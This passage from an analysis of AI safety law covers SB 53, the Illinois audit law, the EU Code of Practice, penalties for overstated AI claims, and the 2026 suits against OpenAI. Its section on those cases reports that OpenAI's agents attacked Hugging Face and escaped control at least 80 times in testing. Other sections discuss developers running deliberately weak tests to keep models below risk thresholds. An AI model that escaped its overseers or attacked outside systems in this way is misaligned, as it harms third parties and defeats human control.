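All three laws also require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. State officials may therefore learn about a system like Anthropic's Model 2 before Anthropic's rivals do, and these summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

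SB 53 may increase the chance that a false claim is exposed more than it increases the penalty for making one. It forbids developers from punishing employees who report a violation to the attorney general, if their job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. These employees may know about a discarded test that no outsider knows about.

### Which claims the laws reach

The laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

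A developer that inflated its score on a science test such as GPQA Diamond would probably not break any of these laws. OpenAI's comparison of ARC-AGI-3 scores from different harnesses would not fall under them either, because solving puzzle games is not a catastrophic risk. The laws would clearly cover a claim that a model gives no useful help with biological weapons. Whether they cover claims about hacking is less certain, because such claims may concern anything from finding ordinary software flaws to attacking a power grid.

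The wording covers exaggerating risk as well as playing it down, so a developer that knowingly overstated a catastrophic danger to make its model look impressive could also be making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. But most overstatement concerns how useful a product is, and the relevant laws for those claims are older ones on consumer protection and securities.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois and outside evaluation in Europe

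Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) identifies the audit as the main difference between the Illinois law and the other two. From 2028, each large developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it has complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure. Those rules include the ban on misleading statements, so an auditor should have to consider whether the developer's published account of its risks is honest.

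The auditor must have access to all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the rules, assess the developer's internal controls and explain how the auditor did its work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

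The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system. The law does not require the auditor to test any models, so an auditor could confirm that a developer had followed its procedures and still miss a dangerous ability that a weak test harness had hidden.

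A compulsory audit makes a developer's silence more informative. In METR's 2026 exercise, a company could withdraw without the public knowing. In Illinois, the public will know that a report should exist, and a large developer that fails to publish one will risk a fine and attract suspicion. Illinois passed the law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

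The European Union puts more weight on testing the models themselves. Its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that could pose large-scale risks, the Code calls for evaluations by both the developer and qualified independent outsiders. The outside evaluation can be skipped if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searches early but cannot find a qualified evaluator.

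The Code also calls for state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what a realistic attacker could achieve. This addresses understatement more directly than the American laws do, because a developer could breach the Code by testing a model too weakly even if it reported the score accurately.

The AI Act's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose AI models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A developer with revenue of $20 billion could therefore be fined up to $600 million. The grounds for a fine include giving the European Commission misleading information in response to a formal request, but this ground does not cover an inflated score in an advertisement.

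### Penalties for exaggerating AI

American regulators have punished companies, mostly small ones, for exaggerating their AI. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about their use of AI. Delphia had said it used machine learning on its clients' data to choose investments, but it had not built that capability. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, both without admitting or denying the findings.

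The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, acted against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The commission said DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. In 2025 the commission also acted against Workado, which claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. Independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general text. The settlement imposed no fine but barred Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

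Workado's case is the closest of these to a benchmark dispute, but the gap between its claimed and measured accuracy was 45 points, and 53% is little better than chance. A regulator would find it much harder to prove that a two-point lead was deceptive when it came from a defensible choice of harness.

Executives can also face criminal charges personally. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines were doing it by hand. The possibility of prison may deter an executive who would regard a $1 million fine on the company as a business expense.

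### What changes when a developer sells shares

Nate was a private company, so a developer can commit securities fraud without being listed on a stock exchange. But selling shares to the public greatly increases how many people can sue and how much they can claim.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors in a public offering can sue the company if its registration statement, the document that describes the business to buyers, contained a material falsehood or misleading omission. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Damages depend on how far the shares have fallen, and the company can reduce them by showing that something other than the falsehood or omission caused the fall.

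Suppose a developer sells $50 billion of shares, and a false claim about its technology raises the price by 2%, bringing in about $1 billion more. If investors later discover the truth and the shares fall by 10%, their losses could reach $5 billion. Leaving reputation aside, the false claim pays only if the chance of having to cover those losses is below 20%. The possible damages are 5,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, although the possible gain from a false claim is larger too.

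Claims outside the registration statement are harder to punish. An investor who sues over a launch announcement under the general fraud rule must show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. American courts also tend to treat vague boasts as sales talk that no reasonable investor would rely on. They might treat OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model" this way, but might not do the same for a specific score.

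This liability also gives companies a reason to disclose dangers. Anthropic's 93 pages of risks may reflect real concern, but they also make it harder for shareholders who lose money to claim they were not warned.

### The 2026 cases against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, in the largest test so far of a leading developer's safety claims. The state alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that OpenAI had assured the public it ran its experiments under strict controls and constant oversight. But the attorney general's office says OpenAI ignored or missed signs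 that its agents had escaped, and has admitted losing control of them at least 80 times during testing.

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a legal claim over harm to the community. Claims under either can cost a company far more than SB 53's fine. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Taking away profits deters better than a fixed fine because the penalty grows in proportion to the gain. In the earlier example, it would work like a $5 million fine.

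OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. No court has yet tested the allegations.

The case also illustrates how hard it is for a regulator to learn what a developer knew. Bonta had already subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The Vanguard USA reports that, according to the complaint, the company responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. If that is accurate, even a state with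 subpoena power may struggle to establish whether a misleading statement was an honest mistake.

A separate dispute concerns SB 53. In September, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a complaint about OpenAI by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog. In its May framework, OpenAI promised to rate each new model's risk in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no such ratings for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (Capital, 2026), a Romanian account.

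OpenAI denies breaking the law. It assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the basis of its approach to severe risks, and gave Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. But the Midas Project points out that this framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face attack had made most urgent. The accusation comes from a private group and is not a state finding. In August, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

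Other suits concern ChatGPT as a consumer product. In June, the Florida Attorney General accused OpenAI and Sam Altman of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. The ten-count suit also alleges that OpenAI marketed the chatbot as reliable, according to PPC Land. The complaint links the alleged deceit to the rise in OpenAI's value from about $17 billion to over $850 billion. By November, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. The company responded to those suits in October, saying it had built protections for children and would keep improving the model.

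In a private case closer to an ordinary capability claim, a California business owner alleges that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's ability to give reliable business and legal advice, and blames it for defective confidentiality agreements (Daily Journal, *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, 2026). Like the other suits, this one does not concern an inflated benchmark score.

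### Saying less and measuring less

A developer can avoid making a misleading statement by saying nothing. Suppose a voluntary warning about a new danger would bring it reputational benefits worth $50,000, but its lawyers see a 10% chance that a court will later find the warning misleading and impose a $1 million fine. The expected fine is $100,000, so the developer stays silent, even if the warning would have benefited the public. The good-faith exception reduces this risk, but cautious lawyers may not want to rely on it.

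Fewer warnings can still be more useful if those that remain are more honest. The lab in the earlier example, which puts the chance of danger at 20% and acts only above 50%, ignored its rival's warnings because false alarms were so common. Suppose liability cuts the chance of a false alarm from 50% to 10% but also suppresses half the true warnings. A warning now raises the chance to

0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.56,

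so the lab acts. It never hears about half the dangers, but before the penalty it did nothing about any of them.

The required reports limit how much large developers can leave out, but developers can still be vague. OpenAI's promise to rate four kinds of risk gave the Midas Project something specific to check. A framework that promised only to "consider relevant risks" would have been harder to violate. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules therefore encourages them to write vague ones, unless regulators also set a minimum standard.

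Capability thresholds give developers a reason to understate what their models can do. Each large developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and its framework must describe the precautions that follow if a model crosses one. The developer may then have to delay a launch or pay for more security. A low test score would not exempt a developer from the state laws themselves, which apply according to computing power and revenue.

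Suppose delay would cost a developer $40 million, and a weak test would avoid it by keeping the model below the threshold. If there is a 5% chance that anyone will prove the test was misleading, the expected fine is at most $50,000 for one violation. Proof would have to cost the developer another $799 million, beyond the fine, to make honest testing worthwhile. The chance of proof may well be low, because a developer can say it ran the weak test in good faith. Minimum standards for elicitation, like those in the European Code, would make that defence harder.
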